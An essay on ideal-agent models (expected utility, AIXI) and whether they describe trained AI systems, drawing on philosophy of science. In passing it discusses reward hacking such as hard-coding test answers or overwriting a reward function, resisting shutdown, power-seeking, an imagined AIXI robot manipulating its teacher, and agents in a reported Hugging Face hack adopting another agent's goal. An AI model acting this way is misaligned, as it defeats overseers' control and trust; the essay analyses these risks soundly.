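# How Different Readings of Ideal-Agent Models Divide the Debate over AI Agents

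## Two models of an ideal agent, and the ways a false model can be useful

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on two mathematical models of an agent. The older one is the expected-utility maximizer, which chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Economists and philosophers adopted it to study human choice. The other is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real system matches either model. People's choices depart from expected-utility theory in many ordinary situations, and no machine could carry out AIXI's computation.

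Mathematicians have proved theorems about both models. People accept the proofs but disagree about whether the theorems bear on the AI systems that companies actually build, especially trained systems, which are produced by machine learning rather than from a written specification (large language models, for instance). According to one theorem, an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences chooses as if it were maximizing some utility function. One person concludes that capable AI systems will pursue goals single-mindedly. Another replies that no language model has preferences that orderly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A third thinks this exchange is beside the point, because the theorem is about what it means to choose well and doesn't predict how anyone will behave.

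Participants in the debate differ in their reading of the model, meaning their view of what a formal model is for and how it should relate to real systems. Physicists and economists also work with models they know to be false, and philosophers of science have spent decades working out when and why such models are useful. Their distinctions apply fairly well to ideal agents, but the two models need to be described first.

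### Expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An act can lead to several outcomes. Write $P_A(o)$ for the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$, and $U(o)$ for the utility of that outcome, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of the act is then

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected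 utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, so the right choice depends on how far apart the outcomes are, as well as on their ranking.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive those distances from preferences alone. Their main contribution, according to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, was to ground expected utility in axioms about preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble between Cardiff and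 Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Her preferences determine everything about the scale except its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

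The theorem assumes four things about how an agent ranks lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if M is at least as good as L, and N at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
- Continuity: if M falls between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if M is at least as good as L, then mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery leaves their order unchanged.

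Given these four conditions, there exists a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent ranks M at least as high as L exactly when the expected value of $u$ is at least as great under M as under L. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that represents the agent's ranking in this way has the form $u' = au + b$ with $a$ positive. Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility meets all four conditions.

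None of this concerns what goes on inside the agent, which need not compute an expectation or store a table of utilities. Another encyclopedia's article, also titled *Decision Theory*, makes this point about subjective expected utility, the version in which the probabilities are the agent's own. It says that maximization is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, and that a rational agent may use quite a different procedure as long as it chooses "as if" it maximized.

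How much the conditions demand depends on what one means by a preference. Some economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that an agent that must choose something then satisfies completeness automatically. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that one option is better than another, and many of them deny that rationality requires a judgment on every pair. Anyone who applies the theorem to an AI system must choose between these meanings. If the system's preferences simply are its outputs, it satisfies completeness automatically, but an observer learns almost nothing about the system from that. If its preferences are something internal that explains the outputs, completeness is a substantive claim that someone has to investigate.

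A common defence of transitivity is that intransitive preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose someone will swap A for B, then B for C, and will then pay a little to swap C for A. She ends up with what she started with, minus the payment, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Coherence theorems are results which show that having preferences that meet certain conditions is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, or that violating those conditions exposes an agent to such a loss. What these theorems imply about machines is disputed.

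### AIXI

The expected-utility formula requires probabilities, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes as given, but an agent entering an unknown world doesn't have them. To handle this case, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, first defined the best agent for an environment whose probabilities the agent already knows, a step he called unremarkable. He then replaced the known probabilities with a universal distribution over all computable environments. The resulting agent is AIXI.

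The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) together with a reward $r_k$, which is a number. This goes on until cycle $m$, the end of the agent's life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the simplest version of the agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

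The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that serves as a hypothesis about the world, specifying how the world would respond to any sequence of actions. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum restricts the sum to programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards received so far, followed by the possible future ones the agent is considering. AIXI learns only by permanently eliminating programs that get even one past observation wrong.

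The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ weights each program $q$ by its length in bits, $\ell(q)$, so every additional bit halves the weight. Hutter credits Epicurus with the advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham with the preference for simple ones. Ray Solomonoff combined the two ideas in a theory of prediction in the 1960s, and AIXI extends that theory to action.

The square bracket contains the quantity that the agent maximizes, which is the sum of all rewards still to come. Rewards can be sparse. In chess, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The alternating maximums and sums to the left of the bracket represent planning. For each future cycle, the maximum selects the agent's best action, and the sum averages over the environment's possible responses, since the agent can't be sure which will occur.

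As a simple example, suppose that only two programs fit the evidence, one 3 bits long and the other 5, and that AIXI has one cycle left. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing both by their total gives 0.8 and 0.2 without changing which action ranks higher. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the short program is right and 0 if the long one is. Action B earns 0.5 if the short program is right and 1 if the long one is. A's expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so AIXI picks A.

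Adding a second cycle with the same rewards shows why the maxes and sums alternate in the formula. Whichever action the agent takes first, it learns from the reward which program is right. It can then take the better action for that program and earn 1, so starting with A is now worth 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could do no better than A twice, which is worth 1.6. The difference of 0.2 is the value of being able to react, and the formula includes it because the second max is inside the first sum.

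The same toy case exposes a weakness in AIXI, whose choice can depend on which machine runs the programs. A beats B only if the short program has more than two thirds of the weight. If that program is shorter by one bit, it has exactly two thirds, and A and B tie. But a program's length depends on the machine, and Hutter's definition allows "any reasonable U". On a machine that made the two programs equally long, AIXI would pick B. Plenty of evidence reduces the effect of the choice of machine on prediction, but early in the agent's life that choice can determine what the agent does.

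Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He also showed that a variant of AIXI earns, in the long run, as much reward as an agent with full knowledge of its environment could. By his own account, he supported his larger claim, that AIXI is the most intelligent general-purpose agent possible, with forceful arguments and partial proofs. He conceded that some of the kinds of optimality he could prove were weaker than one would like.

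### What AIXI assumes falsely

The model's obvious false assumption is unlimited computation, which Hutter stated explicitly at the start of his 2003 article. AIXI's formula sums over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. AIXI is only computable in the limit, meaning that a procedure exists whose successive guesses eventually settle on the right action, but no one running it can tell when they have settled. Hutter also defined a cut-down agent, AIXItl, and proved it superior to every agent limited to computation time $t$ and program length $l$. AIXItl's computation time grows in proportion to $t \cdot 2^l$, and $2^l$ exceeds $10^{30}$ for programs of 100 bits. Hutter later called this agent intractable too.

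A less conspicuous assumption is that an agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. This separation is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. In Hutter's construction, the agent and the environment are two machines that share one tape for actions and one for perceptions, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. Nothing that happens in the world can read, copy or damage the agent's computation. A real AI system, by contrast, runs on physical chips, and people can inspect it, edit it and switch it off. AIXI's hypotheses about the world also cannot contain an exact copy of AIXI, because every hypothesis is a program and AIXI is not computable.

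The reward channel is also fixed. One part of every input is defined as the reward, and the agent's only goal throughout its lifetime is to maximize the sum of these rewards. Hutter explained that he treated agent and environment asymmetrically because he had people in mind as the environment, and they would want to dictate what is good. Trained systems fit this model poorly. Developers of language models use rewards mostly during training, to adjust the model's parameters, and a deployed model typically receives no reward input.

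Finally, the agent cannot modify itself. The same formula determines every action, and no action changes the formula. In 2012, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain let loose in society and guessed how it would behave. He thought it would likely improve itself, because that helps to increase reward. He thought it likely would not hack its own reward system, as a person takes drugs, because it would die early and lose future reward. It might well manipulate or threaten its teacher. These were informal guesses about mostly unexplored questions. At least the guess about self-improvement cannot be about the agent in the formula, which already acts optimally by its own measure and cannot act on any part of itself. It is about a physical machine that resembles AIXI, and people who read the model differently disagree about how a machine could resemble AIXI in the relevant way.

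### Three reasons for putting a falsehood into a model

An idealization is a deliberate falsehood in a model. The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, stresses that it is deliberate and distinguishes it from errors, lies and hypotheses. On his account, scientists withdraw a hypothesis once they find it false, but they use an idealization knowing from the start that it is false. An idealization typically sets some quantity to an extreme, such as zero friction or an infinite population, and AIXI's infinite computing power is another example. Critics and defenders of AIXI agree that it cannot run on any computer, but that alone does not show whether the model is useful. To judge that, we also need to know why the model assumes infinite computing power.

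*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) distinguishes Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization, a division other philosophers have since used as a starting point. A later survey, *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014), stresses that each kind has its own justification.

The Galilean kind, which comes from a 1985 paper by the philosopher Ernan McMullin, is a distortion that scientists make to keep a problem tractable and expect to remove later. For example, a physicist modeling a puck sliding over an ice rink may set friction to zero, then add a term for it when she needs a better answer. The practice is named after Galileo, who wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance. He had no vacuum, so he studied the least resistant setting he could find and assumed that bodies would fall in roughly the same way in a vacuum. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and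 Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) points out that once better computers or better mathematics remove the obstacle, the distortion is no longer justified. McMullin required only that scientists be able to make the correction in principle, guided by theory, because that ability is the evidence that the idealized model was approximately true.

Knuuttila and Morgan argue in *Deidealization* that the picture of correcting a model by reversing its idealizations is too simple and often misguided, since modellers who try it end up recomposing or reformulating the model. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that the standard account has itself become too idealized, but they argue from examples in physics that looser comparisons with more realistic theories can still justify using an idealized model. AIXI illustrates the difficulty, because removing its unlimited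 computation changes much more than adding friction to an equation, which only adds a term. The sum over all programs has to be replaced by a particular search that uses limited computation, and the theorems have to be proved again for the new agent, if they still hold.

Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference to the behaviour under study. Its false assumptions indicate which factors do not matter, so nobody plans to correct them. The standard example is Boyle's law: at a constant temperature, the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks. One derivation assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. They do, but at low pressure the collisions do not affect the prediction, so a faster computer would be no reason to include them. Someone who treats an ideal agent as a minimal model holds that having goals and planning for them produces the behaviour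 of interest, and that a real system's computational limits change nothing essential about it.

Multiple-models idealization means using several incompatible models of the same thing for different purposes. Making a model more precise often makes it less general, so no single model is best for every purpose. Weisberg's example is the United States National Weather Service, which uses three models that contradict one another because together they give the most accurate forecasts. Walmsley (2018), in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that Weisberg's category mischaracterizes this sort of ensemble forecasting. The general idea still holds, though, and a researcher might use AIXI to think about learning in unknown environments and a quite different model to think about how training shapes a neural network, without expecting ever to combine the two.

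Rohwer and Rice argue that the list is missing one item. They point to the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used to explain why animals often hold back in fights. Hawks escalate until someone gets hurt or the opponent flees; doves display and retreat if the opponent escalates. Let $V$ be the value of the contested resource and $C$ the harm from an injury, with $C$ greater than $V$. Hawks can then spread in a population of doves, and doves in a population of hawks, and the mixture is stable when the proportion of hawks is $V/C$. The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and pairs off at random. Rohwer and Rice say that making it more realistic would not help, because Maynard Smith and Price wanted to show that selection among individuals could produce restraint, not to describe how it did so in any species. A theorem about an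 ideal agent can similarly establish that a certain kind of dangerous behaviour is possible for an agent that pursues a goal well. Used that way, it provides no estimate of how likely the behaviour is in a trained system.

### From kinds of idealization to readings

Mäki departs from Weisberg on one point that matters for AI. He regards these as different functions that the same idealization can perform, so two people can use the same assumption for different purposes. His example is economists who assume a closed economy, with no exports or imports. The assumption is literally false of every country, but economists who make it may be making any of several claims that could be true: that trade is negligible for the purpose at hand, that the model applies only to nearly closed economies, that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable, or that a later version of the model will drop it.

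The assumption that AIXI has unlimited computation can be read in the same ways. It may mean that the limits of real systems barely affect the behaviour in question, which one could test by comparing systems with different amounts of computing power. It may mean only that AIXI applies where those limits are slight, which leaves open whether any existing system qualifies. A writer may also adopt the assumption just to simplify the proofs, which it plainly does, without claiming anything about real machines. Finally, the assumption may come with a promise of a more realistic version later, which Hutter partly kept with AIXItl.

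Two readings of ideal-agent models grow out of Galilean idealization. The first treats the model as an approximate description, which should match a real system's behaviour or workings to within a stated error, as a frictionless puck matches a real one over a short slide. The second treats it as a limiting case, which real systems approach as some quantity, such as computing power or training, grows. A system can be approaching a limit and still be far from it, so a model that works as a limiting case may be a poor approximate description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* states the condition for the limiting-case reading, which is that a system's behaviour must come closer to the ideal as its properties do. Some limits don't meet this condition and so are misleading about real systems.

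Weisberg's scheme covers models that scientists use to represent things. Two uses of ideal agents fall outside it because neither is meant to represent an actual system.

An ideal agent can serve as a normative standard, which shows how well an agent could do, whether or not any agent does so. Expected-utility theory has long been used both as such a standard and as a model of actual choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice, economists often use the theory to describe how people decide, or only to predict their choices without any claim about their psychology, while philosophers use it to say how people should decide. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many situations in which people's choices depart from the theory. Their findings count against it as a description and as a predictor, but do not settle whether people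 should maximize expected utility, because failing to meet a standard is not evidence against the standard.

The remaining reading treats an ideal agent as a solution in principle, meaning a program that would solve a problem if it had unlimited computing power. Researchers study such a program to learn what the problem is. Hutter gave the best argument for the value of doing this. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial because a program could search every possible game to the end. Driving a car or surviving in the wild would still not be trivial, because nobody has said exactly what would count as solving those problems. Limited computing power was therefore never the only obstacle, and Hutter proposed AIXI as a mathematical definition of the problem of AI. Researchers can accept AIXI as a definition without believing that any future machine will resemble it.

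Hutter reads AIXI in several ways. In the 2012 article, he describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm, and as a mathematical "solution" (his quotation marks) of the AI problem. He also derives it as the agent that scores highest on a universal measure of intelligence, which makes it a standard. And he suggests that researchers regard existing approaches to AI as effective approximations of the theory, much as physicists regard limited models as approximations of a deeper one. This last suggestion comes closest to a claim about real systems, and he offers the least argument for it. The optimality proofs concern AIXI and do not establish whether a method invented for other reasons approximates it in any useful sense.

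Economists have had a similar dispute. In a well-known 1953 essay, Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximize their expected returns. Critics had studied actual firms and found that they do not try to, but Friedman replied that firms behave as if they did. Many commentators took this to mean that the truth of a theory's assumptions never matters. Mäki finds a more sensible claim in the essay, which is that firms have other motives too, but in competitive markets these have a negligible effect on the outcomes the theory is about. He thinks Friedman defended this claim confusedly. If that was the claim, the critics could not refute it just by interviewing managers about their aims. They would have had to show that the other motives change prices or output.

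According to Mäki, people in such disputes often judge an idealization by a function it does not serve. For instance, they may mistake a benchmark, which is used to measure deviations, for a minimal model, which isolates a real cause. Defenders can make this mistake as easily as critics. Someone who establishes a result about a normative standard and then uses it as a forecast has changed readings, and must provide the evidence that a forecast requires.

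| Reading | Claim about real systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate description | The behaviour or workings of a given system match the model to within a stated error. | Measurements of that system that fall outside the error. |
| Limiting case | Systems come closer to the model as computing power, training or some other quantity grows. | Behaviour that levels off short of the model, or moves away from it, as the quantity grows. |
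| Minimal model | The few factors in the model produce the behaviour in question, and the omitted ones make no difference to it. | An omitted factor that changes the behaviour when someone varies it. |
| One of several incompatible models | The model captures one aspect of a system well enough for one purpose. | A rival model that serves the same purpose better. |
| Normative standard | None about how systems behave; the model fixes how well they could do. | An agent that does better by the same measure, or a good argument that the measure rewards the wrong thing. |
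| Solution in principle | None about any particular system; the model specifies what solving the problem would mean. | A proof that the program would fail even with unlimited computing power, or a demonstration that its assumptions remove the part of the problem that matters. |

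## The models as approximate descriptions of trained systems

A theorem about ideal agents supports a forecast about a real AI system only if the system resembles the ideal agent in the respects that the theorem depends on. Critics of such forecasts argue that trained systems do not. A forecast based on an ideal agent, like one based on a frictionless puck, needs an estimate of its error. Anyone who predicts that a language model will resist shutdown, on the grounds that an ideal agent would, needs to estimate that error for the language model. The same applies to reassuring forecasts. Hutter's guess that a robot with an AIXI brain would not hack its own reward system is evidence about a trained robot only if the two are alike in the relevant respects.

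The critics locate the failure of resemblance in different places. They also disagree, usually without mentioning it, about what resemblance would be.

### Matching behaviour and matching internal workings

A model fits a system's behaviour if the system chooses roughly as the model would over some range of situations. It fits the system's internal workings if the system has parts that do the jobs of the model's parts. For the expected-utility maximizer, those parts assign probabilities, rank outcomes, and use both to pick an act. A chess engine that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written function fits fairly well in both ways. A huge lookup table of the same engine's moves would fit only in behaviour. Another engine might have all the right parts but fit poorly in behaviour, because its search stops too early and it plays badly.

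A model that fits a system's behaviour under tested conditions can fail under others. Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat. It seems to pursue a temperature, but if we wire its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder. To keep succeeding after such rewirings, an agent would need to track what each mechanism does.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem to this effect, which Levine explains with a medical example. Treatment A works only when a hidden variable is 1, and treatment B works only when it is 0, in which case B cures half the patients. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$, tells the agent the value of $\alpha$, and records the value at which the agent switches treatments. If the agent switches from B to A when $\alpha$ passes 0.4, it is acting as if A cures 75% of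 patients when the variable is 1, because 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6 × 0.5. By repeating this across many interventions, the experimenter can reconstruct the agent's causal model of whatever affects its score. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always chooses optimally, and approximate if its choices are slightly worse than optimal.

Levine notes that the observer must already know the agent's utility function, because without further assumptions the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a world model and a goal. Levine also notes that the theorem does not show how the agent represents the causal model, or whether it represents it at all. Competent behaviour in enough situations shows that the information is there in some form, but not that the agent's internal workings match those of an ideal agent.

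### Reasons to expect a fit

The reading that the critics attack does appear in the literature. Levine gives two reasons to expect agents to behave like utility maximizers. First, cyclic preferences can lose an agent money, so competition may over time select agents that are "well modeled as maximizing an objective", even if nobody designed them that way. Second, reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, explicitly encodes an objective by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward.

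The first reason supports only the claim that the models fit some of a system's behaviour. In competition, an inconsistency harms an agent when a rival finds it and profits from it. If an agent's preferences cycle among three options that nobody ever offers it together, the cycle does it no harm and can persist indefinitely. The second reason concerns the training process, so it needs a further argument to apply to the system that training produces.

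Levine also calls the utility-maximizer picture's assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback. A real agent can't update its beliefs exactly or compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. If the world has 30 features that are each on or off, an exact belief must cover more than a billion combinations. An agent that treats the features as independent needs only 30 numbers, but it will miss any connections among the features.

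Levine's second model, the active predictor, comes from theoretical neuroscience and has this kind of shortcut built in. The agent picks the best approximate belief from a limited family that it can handle. Its goal is also a probability distribution, $g$, over the observations it would like to receive. It prefers policies with a low value of

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,[-\log g(x_t)]\;-\;\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t).$$

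The first term is how surprising the agent's future observations $x_t$ would be, on average, to someone who expected the goal to come true. The second is how much the agent expects to learn from those observations about the hidden state of the world, $z_t$.

Suppose a creature's goal distribution gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Warmth then has a surprise of about 0.15 bits and cold about 3.32 bits. With a coat, the creature has an 80% chance of being warm, so its expected surprise is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32, or about 0.79 bits. Without the coat, it has a 30% chance of being warm, and its expected surprise is about 2.37 bits. It therefore puts on the coat, unless it would learn at least 1.6 bits more about its surroundings by going without.

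Without the second term, the active predictor is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the sum of $\log g(x_t)$ over time. The second term makes it value information directly. A utility maximizer values information only because its exhaustive planning finds later uses for it, so Levine describes the extra term as a substitute for that planning that requires less computation. A system could therefore make much the same choices as a utility maximizer in many situations and still work quite differently inside.

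### Separate beliefs, goals and plans

The expected-utility formula keeps probabilities and utilities separate, so we can replace the utilities, leave the probabilities alone, and get the best act for the new goal. The separation is slightly less complete in AIXI, whose hypotheses predict rewards along with observations, but its planning is still separate from its hypotheses. The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Orthogonality is expensive* that trained agents often lack this structure.

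The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI's intelligence and goals can vary independently. Millidge disputes that we should expect a running system to switch freely among goals, though not that someone could design an AI for any goal. A system could switch this way if its world model, planner and reward function were interchangeable components, but many trained agents have no planner. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns which action to take, or how much reward to expect, without simulating the consequences of its actions.

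A delivery robot might be trained with a reward at the left-hand door. If someone changed the goal to the right-hand door, a robot that plans with a map could find it immediately, while one that has only learned to turn left at the junction would keep turning left. Developers accept this inflexibility because planning takes a lot of computation. With three possible actions at each of ten steps, a planner that checks every sequence must consider 59,049 of them before its first move, whereas a learned policy produces an action straight away. The robot that learned to turn left may also lack the knowledge a new goal would require. Millidge points out that agents trained end to end on a single reward, like the original deep Q-learning systems, learn only what bears on that reward and cannot later recover what they ignored.

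This objection concerns the robot's internal workings, so it does not show that the robot fails to maximize expected utility in the behavioural sense. An agent that cares only about the left-hand door has no reason to be good at finding the right-hand one. A better behavioural test would be to block the usual corridor and see whether the robot finds another way to the same door.

Several readers replied to Millidge on the forum LessWrong. Some said that the orthogonality thesis was only ever about which minds are possible, and that a weak version of it is enough to make dangerous AI the default. Another observed that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, have limited runtime orthogonality because they can pursue almost any goal that a human might plausibly have. This seems right, and it weakens the objection for language models. One model will help plan a wedding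 or debug a program on request, using the same knowledge for both, however tangled its internals are.

A third reply accepted Millidge's premise that a system most easily takes on the goals its training favours, but drew a more worrying conclusion. Although a chatbot would then be easy to align with friendly conversation, an agent trained to win long games would be easy to align with seeking power.

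The defenders also have a theorem, which Levine reports from a follow-up by Richens, Everitt and David Abel. It concerns agents that generalize across a large family of multi-step goals. The probabilities with which the environment moves from state to state can be recovered from such an agent's policy, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals made of $n$ sub-goals. The left-turning robot does not generalize in this way, but for systems that do, "no world model" can only mean no *separate* world model. Millidge himself treats full separation as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and thinks the shape of that trade-off will determine whether the future has a few very general systems or many specialized ones.

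### Reward and the goals of a trained system

AIXI's goal is reward, by definition. People who assume that a system trained with reinforcement learning will also have reward as its goal can apply conclusions about AIXI to it almost directly. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against this assumption. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. If the task is eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza for the reward signal. This definition is behavioural, since an agent can meet it without representing reward internally, but Turner's argument is about how reward affects a network during training.

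The simplest policy-gradient methods, which are the kind of training he had in mind, adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\, r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ after history $h$. Suppose a robot has one parameter, starting at 0, and turns towards the pizza with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.5. It turns that way and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ rises by $1-p=0.5$, and $p$ rises to about 0.62. The reward fixed the size of the adjustment and then dropped out of the story. The robot is now likelier to head for the pizza, and nothing in the calculation gave it a concept of reward.

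Turner's point counts heavily against AIXI as a description of trained systems but hardly at all against the expected-utility maximizer, which may have any utility function, so the robot might still maximize pizza. But the point does take away the easy way of finding out what a trained system maximizes, if it maximizes anything. Levine concedes this in a footnote to his remark that reinforcement learning encodes an objective. He cites Turner's essay, along with experiments in which agents pursued unintended goals outside their training environment, and says that a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. People worried about dangerous AI have no obvious reason to prefer an unknown utility function to a known one.

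Defenders of the older view have replied that Turner's title conflates the training algorithm with the policy it produces. The algorithm does search for policies that earn high reward, even if the resulting policy does not seek reward. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay, adds that learning from feedback and acting on what was learned happen at separate times in a system whose training has ended, but together in a continual learner such as a human. Turner's argument therefore applies most clearly to a model with frozen parameters. In 2023, Turner himself added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. This excludes agents that plan by predicting their reward and choosing the action that scores best, and "reward optimizer" describes those agents rather well.

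Turner's critics most often object that language models do cheat to get better scores, which is known as reward hacking. Turner has since answered that the term covers two behaviours. A model that hard-codes the answers to unit tests has found an unintended way to do well at the task, whereas a reward optimizer would target the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. He thinks developers have seen plenty of the first and very little of the second. But he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about it. He has also dropped one of his original arguments, which assumed that a system would form its goals before it knew what reward was.

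A person's reading of the model also affects which research they think is worthwhile. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), Turner went on to criticize a popular strategy for making AI safe, which is to capture what we want in a training objective, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. He argued that every step involves an unnecessary assumption or a serious and unnecessary difficulty. The last step amounts to trying to turn a trained system into the ideal agent, which would make sense if training already tended to produce one.

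### One agent or many services

Both models describe a single agent with a single goal, and AIXI pursues its goal until the end of its life. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that researchers had taken this picture from an idealized model of human decision makers. In an earlier talk, transcribed as EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), he said that the intelligent systems we know are people, and that if we abstract heavily from people we get rational, utility-directed agents. But by then researchers could look at actual AI systems, which come out of research and development and perform tasks for someone with bounded time and resources.

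In Drexler's alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services, very capable AI consists of many such systems, including ones that help to develop others. Somebody might build an open-ended agent as one product among many, but progress would not require it. His objection is mainly about behaviour and how the parts of an AI economy fit together, and it does not dispute the axioms of expected utility. We could describe a translation service as maximizing the quality of one document over the next ten minutes, but such a maximizer gains nothing from money or computing power that arrives after that, so arguments about agents that gather resources for the long run barely apply to it.

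The usual reply is that people will build open-ended agents because they are useful. An owner who wants more money would rather have an AI that earns it than a catalogue of services. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, which reviews Drexler's proposal alongside the pressures towards agentic systems, leaves open whether power-seeking agents are the default outcome. Developments since 2019 favour the reply. Levine notes that the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, run code and carry out complex projects. By May 2026, AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. Earlier systems reached that success rate only on tasks that take seconds. Levine also cites the hacking of the website Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another AI agent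 had given them.

None of this completely refutes Drexler, since even a sixteen-hour task is a task that ends. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident were not providing a service anyone had requested, so "bounded services" was a poor description of what they were doing. Drexler made a more modest claim when he restated his view four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*. He suggested *expanding* what people count as superintelligence to include compositions of AI systems, with general intelligence as a property of the whole collection. This claim can be true even if some of the components are agents.

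### A single coherent goal

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised the objection from practice in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He disagrees with people who think that misaligned AI is inevitable. Their argument, as he roughly summarizes it, is that developers train AI systems on many kinds of tasks and gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the systems will learn to seek power in general and apply that lesson in the real world. Amodei replies that this is a vague conceptual argument with many hidden assumptions, which its supporters mistake for a proof. One of the most important of these assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a purely consequentialist way.

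Amodei thinks Anthropic's research suggests that models are much more psychologically complex than the theory assumes. On his account, they pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from their initial training text, and later training mostly selects among these personas instead of installing a new goal. He adds that training can teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the method from the goal. He moves between the two standards of fit here. His claim that practice has diverged from the theory is about behaviour, but he explains the divergence by what he thinks is happening inside the models.

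He rejects the ideal agent as a description of trained systems but still thinks AI could be dangerous. He accepts what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the pessimistic position, in which models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. He also expects more capable models to be coherent over longer periods, because longer tasks demand it. In a footnote he adds that the theory's other assumptions should make us less worried about its specific story and more worried about behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

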